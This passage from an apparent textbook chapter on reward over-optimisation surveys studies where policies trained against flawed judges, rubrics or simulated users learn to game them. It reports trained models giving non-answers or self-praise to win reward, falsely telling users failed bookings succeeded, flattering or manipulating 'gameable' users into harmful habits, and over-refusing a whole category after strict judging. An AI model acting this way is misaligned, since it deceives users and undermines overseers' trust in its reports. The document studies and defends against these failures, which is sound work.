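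Wrongly accepting a particular kind of answer did more damage. When the reward accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero because the models began to write Python-like code and make up its output. In another version, the reward accepted answers that were close to correct, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave.

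Egashira and colleagues found that a collapse could occur even when the reward initially accepted very few wrong answers, so the overall error rate did not predict the outcome. Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit is a separate problem.

Random errors can still be harmful, since random flips produced most of the over-optimisation seen with AlpacaFarm's simulated labels. Egashira and colleagues may have found a different result because they applied random errors to fresh responses throughout training, so the errors could average out. A reward model trained once on a limited set of flipped labels can turn that noise into fixed errors.

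### Fixed pairs and online scoring

Suppose one response in a million is bad in a particular way. A fixed dataset of 10,000 preference pairs contains 20,000 responses, so the rater will almost certainly never see a response of this kind, let alone reward it. An online run with two million samples, like those of Ziegler and colleagues, would include about two even if the policy never changed. If the rater scores them highly, training makes such responses more common, and the rater then rewards them more often. Other changes in the policy could also make them common partway through the run.

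Training on fixed pairs has a different weakness, because the rater never scores what the policy writes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. With a weak KL penalty, most runs produced their best summaries after about a quarter of the data and then got worse. A model's ability to distinguish the preferred summary in a pair from the rejected one barely predicted the quality of the summaries it wrote. GPT-4 judged that quality, so human judges might find that it peaked at a different point in training.

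Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model or an online rater. An online rater could have marked down the worsening summaries if it had recognised the problem. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training can expose ranking failures that fixed comparisons miss, but only among responses the policy produces. Online scoring thus gives the rater more chances to correct or mislead the policy, depending on how good the rater is. Either way, people need to read responses from several stages of training, since those from before training may no longer be representative.

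### Which errors carry over to new questions

In the 2% example, the overrated responses are of a kind the policy can produce repeatedly. A rater can also make a one-off error, such as accepting the wrong date for a particular battle. In the preprint *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested which errors affect a policy's answers to questions it never trained on.

In 814 training runs, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only when the rater was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used GRPO with a KL penalty for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three public datasets, and ended with a test on about 750 new questions.

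The raters included an answer key, five open judges about the same size as the policies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge. The smaller judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct. With a pass mark of 50%, the judge built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tried higher pass marks. In the strictest version, they raised the mark until a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

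#### Verdicts on single answers

Errors about single answers barely carried over to new questions. On the training questions, judges accepted their own policies' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, which shows that each policy had learned what its own judge would accept. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

The same thing happened with a rater designed to accept a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a scrambling function so that they had nothing visible in common. After the policies were trained, the rater accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, which is the chance rate. The policies had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward, and there was no pattern they could apply to new questions.

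Correct verdicts on single answers didn't carry over much to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained model, which sampled 32 answers to every question and answered "I don't know" where the fewest samples agreed. It abstained as often as the trained policy did. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the untrained model, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. Yue and Vance estimate that a knowledgeable rater added about one corrected answer per hundred new questions. Training mostly taught the policies to use their own confidence to decide when to abstain, without needing 32 samples.

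#### Twelve answers about former capitals

Errors about a *kind* of question did carry over. The 750 training questions from the PopQA dataset included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. It rejected "Rome" despite giving it a 96% chance of being right, because its pass mark was about 98%.

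Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in the training questions. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states. After training with the strict judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187, but for only 1% of the present-day states whose capitals it could name before.

To test whether the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed set of verdicts and varied only those twelve. The set came from a more lenient version of the Qwen judge, with the pass mark chosen so that it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former capitals when the twelve answers were rewarded and 90% when they were all rejected. Each condition was run three times, and Llama refused far more capitals in every run with the twelve rejected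 than in any run with them accepted. This is strong evidence that a few verdicts can determine how a policy treats a whole category, even with a fairly lenient rater.

The policies also became stricter than the judges that trained them. With the strictest pass mark, Llama refused 62–95% of the former capitals that its judge would have accepted. The judges were only more likely to reject answers about former states, while the policies came close to never answering. A judge's false rejection rate for a category may therefore underestimate how often the trained policy will refuse.

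The reward had changed whether the policy answered but left most of its knowledge of the capitals intact. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", so that Llama had to answer, it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had previously refused to give.

#### Why the usual numbers hid the loss

Accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" gave little sign of the problem. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions asked for a former capital that Llama knew, so refusing all 11 would raise the overall refusal rate by about 1.5 percentage points. In the experiment with the twelve verdicts, the policies abstained on 6–8% of test questions whether or not they had stopped answering questions about former capitals. The average score was 74.1 with the twelve verdicts accepted and 71.4 with them rejected, a difference that a developer could easily attribute to ordinary variation between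 runs.

Strict judges caused a larger drop in the score, but that drop looked like the usual effect of strictness. Yue and Vance compared policies trained with these judges to policies trained on an answer key that also rejected correct answers at random. When the two groups abstained equally often, they declined nearly the same number of questions they could have answered, 25.5 and 26.6 per hundred questions. The judges had shifted these refusals into particular categories without increasing the total, so the loss showed up only when refusals were counted by category.

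#### Five judges, and no judge

The table compares several raters on PopQA. A score of 100 means every new question was answered correctly, and "I don't know" earns 50. The last two columns show the share of known former capitals that each policy refused after training.

| Rater used in training | Llama's score | Refused, Qwen | Refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 80.7 | – | – |
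| Answer key | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, 50% pass mark | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, strictest pass mark | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |
| Majority of five judges, equally strict | 67.6 | 85% | 95% |
| The model's own majority answer | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |

The five-judge vote did not protect the category, although it told right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members did. The judges made many of the same mistakes as one another, as did the safety judges that Schwinn and colleagues tested. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, about as many as a single strict judge. With a lower pass mark it would have rejected only two to four, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with that version.

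The reward in the last row of the table uses no judge and no labelled answers. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the only one to earn a full reward. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across both models and all three datasets, training with this reward came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key on average, and the policies kept about nine in ten of the former capitals they knew.

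The method works when agreement between samples is a good sign of accuracy. On the TriviaQA dataset, Qwen was so overconfident that its answers reached 50% accuracy only when about 29 of the 32 samples agreed. The threshold of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the policy finished 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Two runs with a threshold of 27 closed the gap, but a developer would need some labelled questions to find the right threshold.

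#### From trivia to harmful requests

In the former-capitals result, a judge rejected correct answers. Harmful compliance involves the opposite error, in which the judge accepts a kind of response that people would want refused. A result from Yue and Vance suggests that such errors can carry over too. On the dataset where strict judges still accepted enough wrong answers to test this, policies answered more of the new questions on which only their own judge would have accepted the wrong answer. Rewarding long answers produced longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, so a rater's preferences about form can carry over as well.

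But these questions had short answers that someone could look up, unlike the question of whether to help with a "firm" letter to a debtor. A policy can also comply with such a request in part, which isn't possible when the only choices are to answer or say "I don't know." The KL penalty also kept the policies close to the untrained models, and the effects were weaker in three smaller models.

Yue and Vance started on a refusal task. Two untrained models responded to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, and two judges scored the responses. The judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster in particular categories, so the task could not test whether a policy would learn such a pattern, and Yue and Vance did not train a model on it. The preprint therefore can't show whether a judge that wrongly accepts a few scam messages would teach a policy to help with scams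 in general. It also gives no reason to expect the model's own majority answer to work as a reward on refusal tasks. If a model complies with a harmful request in 30 of 32 samples, rewarding the majority answer would reinforce the compliance.

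## Answers that satisfy the rater without doing the task

Someone who asks for a bug fix wants the program to work. An LLM judge that only reads the reply can't run the program, so it has to rely on the code and the description of what changed. A policy can raise its score by fixing more bugs or by writing replies that read more like fixes. When the bugs are hard, the second is easier to learn, so training produces replies that only appear to comply.

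### Preferred more often, satisfactory less often

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *HRLAIF* with an ordinary RLAIF pipeline at Tencent. GPT-3.5 labelled responses to 18,500 prompts, and the policy had 13 billion parameters. About 20 annotators, who didn't know which model had written what, then judged responses to 240 new prompts. They compared each response with one from the model before this training, and also marked each response on its own as satisfactory or not.

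The trained policy won 58.1% of the comparisons, but the share of satisfactory responses fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. Both can happen because the win rate measures how often the trained policy's response is better, while the satisfaction rate measures how often it is good enough. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, training adds welcome detail to 20 answers that were already satisfactory and makes five other satisfactory answers unsatisfactory by adding a false claim, while the other 75 pairs are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the trained policy scores 57.5% but has five fewer satisfactory answers.

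Li and colleagues found much the same when they read the responses. Both models correctly answered what a $25 haircut costs with a 15% tip, and the trained one won by showing how it had worked out the tip. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, the original model gave only the line, while the trained one added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately.

The labels seem to be the cause. GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 78% of open questions, but on only 56% of maths problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, about as often as guessing would. It tended to prefer more detailed answers, whether or not they were right. When the researchers supplied standard answers and had it check those first, agreement rose to 80% or more on both kinds of problem. A policy trained on the improved labels, along with some extra harmful prompts, won 56.9% of comparisons and gave satisfactory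 responses 65.0% of the time.

Satisfaction fell by only 11 responses out of 240, which could be chance. The fall is more likely to be real because satisfaction dropped further later in training, to 54.6%, and the average score on four standard tests fell from 47.3 to 39.4 by step 360.

### Judging without a reference answer

A *reference answer* is an answer known to be right, which the judge can compare with the response. Without one, the judge has to work out whether the response is correct, and it may accept a response that only looks correct. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference answer changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. On a subset that people had also marked, the changes generally brought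 the judges closer to the human verdicts.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against such a judge. The model answered school maths problems and judged its own answers without a reference. Over two rounds, Zhou used DPO to train it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and checked its answers to 1,319 test questions against a key it never saw when answering or judging. The judge passed 72% of the answers before training and 94% afterwards, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

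When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead of for passing the judge, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy did not grow, and accuracy rose by about three points. So the judge's verdicts, not DPO itself, caused the inflation.

If a share $a$ of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, its pass rate is

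$$a\,t+(1-a)\,f.$$

Before training, the pass rate was about $0.21\times0.96+0.79\times0.65=0.72$. The pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong, so the danger is small when the policy is usually right and greatest on tasks it mostly fails. When Zhou let the model reason, it got 84% of the answers right and the judge overrated it by only nine points.

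Judges that were not used in training also accepted the wrong answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Using a panel of three judges as the reward didn't help either. The policy learned to satisfy all three, and the share of its wrong answers that the whole panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

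When the prompt told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the response if unsure, it still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems unaided, so it was able to catch the errors but often failed to when it saw a finished answer first. Zhou also trained a policy on a version of the judge that solved each problem without seeing the response, and that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

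Having the judge answer first requires a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also requires an answer that a program can match exactly, which a proposal for a museum exhibit doesn't have. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma policy, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

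Judges without a reference answer can also be too strict. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used questions about solar-cell research, some of which required statistics drawn from many papers. Without a reference, Claude Opus could not verify such figures, and it rejected 31% of the correct answers. A policy trained on those verdicts might learn to avoid giving figures.

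Reference answers help a judge most when there is a single right answer. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, was 92% with a reference and 65% with neither a reference nor the source material. Part of the gain arises because correct answers in that test repeat the reference. When many answers are acceptable, the judge may penalise a good one for differing from the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes this problem in short factual answers, where judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers the references leave out.

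### What a rubric leaves open

When developers use a rubric for tasks with many acceptable answers, the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria the judge marks as met. Checking criteria is easier than judging overall quality. In exam marking, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones as long as they had a rubric. Without one, scores were inflated and the judges agreed less. But those rubrics gave nearly all the weight to the official answer, which open-ended tasks don't have.

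For the earlier question about stopping a prescribed medicine, a criterion might require the response to name a withdrawal symptom and explain when to seek help. "Stopping suddenly can cause problems, so talk to your doctor" does neither, but a careless judge might mark the criterion as met because the sentence is on topic. The policy would then have a sentence that earns reward on many medical questions.

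Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often policies gain credit this way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

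With the weak judge, the share of the policy's new credit given for things that all three outside models marked as missing rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

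Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to help classify 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly marked a criterion as met, and found three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. The judge gave credit to responses that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, only implied what the criterion required, or made a related point instead of the required one. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

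A stronger judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the policy was trained with a stronger judge, models grading with the rubric still preferred it to the original, but models judging overall quality without the rubric preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but scored lower for factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so an extra false claim didn't lower the score unless a criterion happened to cover it. The policy may not have got worse, because the judges without a rubric were also models and could have been wrong.

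#### Planting a flaw in the judge

With ordinary judges, it is hard to tell which preference a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known flaw to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions. Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had one chosen feature. Recording the rubric score and the bonus separately showed when the policy began to exploit the bonus, and the table gives that training step.

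| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | not exploited | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | not exploited |

In all six exploited settings, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy learns to exploit a feature sooner if good answers already tend to contain it, because training on the rubric then makes the feature more common. Self-praise fits this explanation. In the first 60 steps, its odds of appearing in a good answer were about half those in a bad one, and the policies took longest to exploit it. With six runs, though, the pattern is only suggestive.

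Self-praise also did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the rubric alone, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Such a decline may not show up on a general test scored by an LLM judge. On Arena-Hard, the policy that had learned self-praise from the instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the policies learned to satisfy.

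### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first

A developer can test a judge for known flaws before training, but the policy won't necessarily exploit the worst one, because the judge can only reward responses that the policy produces. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore define a pattern's *exposure* as how often the starting policy produces it, multiplied by the judge's false acceptance rate for it. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses with that pattern at each step.

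Here is an invented example with 256 responses per step, the number Lyu and colleagues used.

| Pattern | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Rewarded per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 20% | 256 × 0.04 × 0.20 = 2.0 |
| B | 0.3% | 95% | 256 × 0.003 × 0.95 = 0.7 |
| C | 2% | 60% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.1 |

C should take over first, because the policy collects rewards for it fastest. Testing only the judge would suggest B instead, and sampling only the policy would suggest A.

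A judge that has the reference answer may still accept a response containing no answer. Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO and seven judges that all had the reference answers. Most of the judges accepted some of 14 known kinds of non-answer, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be correct. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted one of them on 85% of the problems.

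The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false acceptance rate in only six of those runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in only two. A judge's ordinary accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. Of two related judges, the one with 98% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the one with 93% accuracy was exploited in one of three.

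Exploitation appeared only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to these problems, so an accepted non-answer scored well above its group's average and got about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy problem. Zhou's results also suggest that hard tasks are the most vulnerable.

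The policy almost never produced these non-answers on its own (19 of 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data, where each pattern replaced between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. Three comparison runs without the added patterns showed no exploitation. The experiment is a good test of what determines which pattern is exploited first, but it can't show how often exploitation arises naturally. Exposure also doesn't predict later changes. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more readily. A developer can calculate exposure only for patterns someone has already thought of.

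### Warning signs during a run

No list of flaws is complete, so the developer also has to monitor the training run. The clearest warning is a judge's score that rises while results on a hidden check stay flat, as in Zhou's experiment. For the check, the developer sets aside questions with known answers, never uses them in the reward, and tests the policy on them at intervals.

When there is no answer key, a stronger judge from another developer can check the training judge's verdicts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes this comparison every 20 steps and tracks an *overclaim fraction*, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. A rising fraction is a good reason to stop and read the responses. A low fraction is less reassuring than agreement with an answer key, because different judges often accept the same wrong answers.

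Response length is less reliable because it can move in either direction. As Zhou's Qwen policy improved at getting wrong answers accepted, those answers became shorter. Exploitation also shortened responses in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, since a non-answer takes few words. But in the three Gemma runs with inflated scores, responses grew so long that 40–44% were cut off, compared with 14% before training. A sudden change in length is worth investigating, but a stable length doesn't rule out a problem.

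A developer can count unsupported claims of completion by taking the highest-scoring responses, finding those that claim the work is correct, finished or tested, and comparing a sample with outside evidence such as the test log. These checks need to be frequent. In five of the six exploited settings in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the rewarded feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of the policy starting to exploit it.

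Comparing early and late responses also reveals changes that are hard to notice in any single response. Wang and colleagues gave an LLM agent the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from the six exploited runs, without telling it what the flaw was. The best version identified the start of exploitation in every run, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six. Because every run contained exploitation, the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

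Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that does not require a second judge. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This difference should shrink as the policy learns to follow the rubric without having it in the prompt. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the outside models' scores peaked. The training judge's score, however, was highest at or near the end. The measure can therefore suggest when to stop training on a weak judge. But it treats the policy's rubric-guided answers as the target, so it could keep improving while the policy learns to satisfy a rubric that leaves out accuracy.

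## Training on the approval of simulated users and audiences

An LLM judge that reads a finished reply can miss a false claim in it. When the rater is the user, the reply also affects the mood, beliefs and information behind the rating. The assistant can then get a higher rating either by helping the user or by making the result look better to them.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant for a television with 8K resolution, buys the one it recommends, and rates the assistant before the delivery arrives. The customer would give 5 if the set turns out to have 8K and 1 if it doesn't. For now they can only go by $\hat p$, their own estimate of the chance that it does, so a reasonable rating is

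$$5\,\hat p+1\,(1-\hat p)=1+4\,\hat p.$$

If the true chance that the set has 8K is 30% and the assistant says so, the rating is 2.2. If the assistant confidently claims that the set has 8K, and the customer becomes 95% sure, the rating is 4.8 for the same television. Recommending a set that really has 8K would also raise $\hat p$, but the shop may not have one, while the assistant can always make a confident claim.

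Users describe themselves as they talk, so a policy trained on their approval can learn to treat different users differently. A policy can also learn to mislead an outside judge, but it usually learns only what works on that judge in general. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people and preference models sometimes prefer a sycophantic answer to a correct one. Later experiments tested whether training on users' approval leads to anything worse than flattery.

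### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Developers have good reasons to want users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward, since users give them for free, although OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this kind of training in four settings where they expected trouble:

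- **Therapy:** the user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking and wants encouragement to carry on.
- **Booking:** the user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant sees.
- **Advice:** the user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as taking up smoking, and then decides.
- **Politics:** the user asks a question that gives away their own views.

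Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations. The policy was Llama 3 8B, after its ordinary safety training. The same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did the rating because Llama was not realistic enough. The researchers averaged the possible ratings as Lee and colleagues did, then treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They had tried asking the models for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down directly, but the models were very bad at giving feedback only occasionally.

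The training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs. After each round, the new policy held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

The original model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In the therapy setting, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about taking medication from work to sell. The trained policy called her plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. In the booking setting, the policy told users that a failed booking had gone through, tried to talk them out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if the booking had not failed. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of the risky choice, and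 simulated users made that choice much more often. It also agreed with political views, however extreme.

The same reward therefore produced harmful compliance, sycophancy and apparent compliance, depending on what would please the user in each setting. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed similarly, so the result probably doesn't depend on having one model play both the assistant and the user.

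#### When only 2% of users are exploitable

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. This is implausible in a setting like therapy, where many people would value an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others, whose profiles described them as independent, rewarded sound advice.

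Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The selection step may partly explain why so few users had this effect. Only the top 6.25% of conversations became positive examples, so if gameable users gave encouragement the highest ratings of all, they could supply nearly a third of those examples. Training on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could also depend heavily on a small group if most users never leave a rating.

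The policy could learn to target gameable users without a profile that called them "gullible". In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both groups, the researchers replaced that description with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The policy learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than before. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the policy could tell them apart only by how they continued. It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

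This makes the harm difficult to find. The policy behaves well when a developer tests it with typical users, much as the models trained by Khursheed and colleagues refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The policy trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and even policies trained only on gameable users often showed little change.

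#### Filtering and added safety data

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour very little in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the policy's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy worked.

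They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This helped more, but none of the four versions they tried worked best everywhere. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy learned from the borderline ones that remained and still ended up writing clearly harmful replies. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy talked users out of booking instead. The filter missed many of these conversations, although its prompt explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors and gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

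A stronger judge might catch more of these cases, since GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024. But the booking result shows why a filter can make things worse. A traveller who is falsely told that a flight is booked will find out at the airport, while one who decides against the trip may never learn that the booking failed.

The researchers also asked a trained policy to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. This did very little to undo the effects of training on the ratings. The policy's reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the user's profile said that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him, and only one of 20 replies advised him against taking it.

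#### How realistic the feedback was

Williams and colleagues consider their simulated feedback plausible for certain minorities of users, but don't claim that it represents users in general. They argue that real feedback could reward the same behaviour because people like to hear that they are right, rate replies before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything the assistant did. Some may also reward harmful replies on purpose. The researchers admit that parts of the setup are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and users in the advice setting always have a good experience after the harmful choice, which raises their later ratings. The study involved no real users, partly because putting them in these settings would have raised ethical problems.

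They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because the danger remains as long as a few users give such feedback. This is a good argument that the risk exists, and the experiments show that training will find exploitable feedback if it is there. But the size of the risk depends on how common such feedback is, which the experiments can't show. The researchers' prompts determined how strongly the gameable users rewarded encouragement, and nobody knows how often or how consistently a real person in that position would press thumbs-up.

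### Simulated customers, voters and readers

Williams and colleagues built the weakness into their simulated users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied an audience that nobody had designed to be exploitable. Their policies, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from politicians' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. El and Zou prompted the models to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source.

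GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. Every member of the audience read two messages, wrote down some thoughts about them, and picked the one they would buy from, vote for or "like". El and Zou compared two ways of training on the results. *Rejection fine-tuning* keeps the message that most of the audience chose, together with the reasoning the policy wrote beforehand, and trains the policy to imitate both. *Text feedback* adds a second task, in which the policy also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought:

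$$\mathcal L=-\log\pi(m_{\text{win}}\mid a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log\pi(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2).$$

Here $a$ is the source text, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two messages, $m_{\text{win}}$ is the more popular message together with its reasoning, $t_i$ is one person's thoughts, and $\lambda$ was 1. The thoughts can show which part of the winning message persuaded people, whereas a vote shows only which message won.

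The table gives the results for text feedback on 1,024 new items per task. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained policy's message to the original model's. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation and for figures that were not in the source.

| Task and policy | Win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
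| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Added figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Added figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Added figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Added figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the speeches also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of dangerous or illegal behaviour in the posts increased too, but stayed below 2%. Rejection fine-tuning raised approval slightly less on average, with broadly similar harms. Llama's social-media posts were the exception under both methods, becoming more popular while containing fewer added figures.

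El and Zou mostly report the harms as relative increases, which make small changes look large. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media was from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024, and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing was from about 23 pitches to 27. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and the share it judged deceptive for the original Llama model varied between 1.8% and 2.5%, so the difference of four pitches could easily be noise. The abstract also pairs this 14.0% with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method.

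They define disinformation as any number or quantity that the source doesn't contain. That definition covers a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78. It would also include a correct figure that the model added from outside the source, and it would miss a false claim with no number in it.

The choice of audience also mattered. El and Zou repeated the experiment with 20 simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. The trained policies won about as often as before or more often, and misrepresentation and populism rose again. But added figures in speeches did not change on average, and dangerous encouragement fell slightly. Policies can evidently become more popular without every kind of harm increasing. Which harms increase seems to depend on details of the simulation that a developer might choose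 without much thought.

### What a simulated audience can establish

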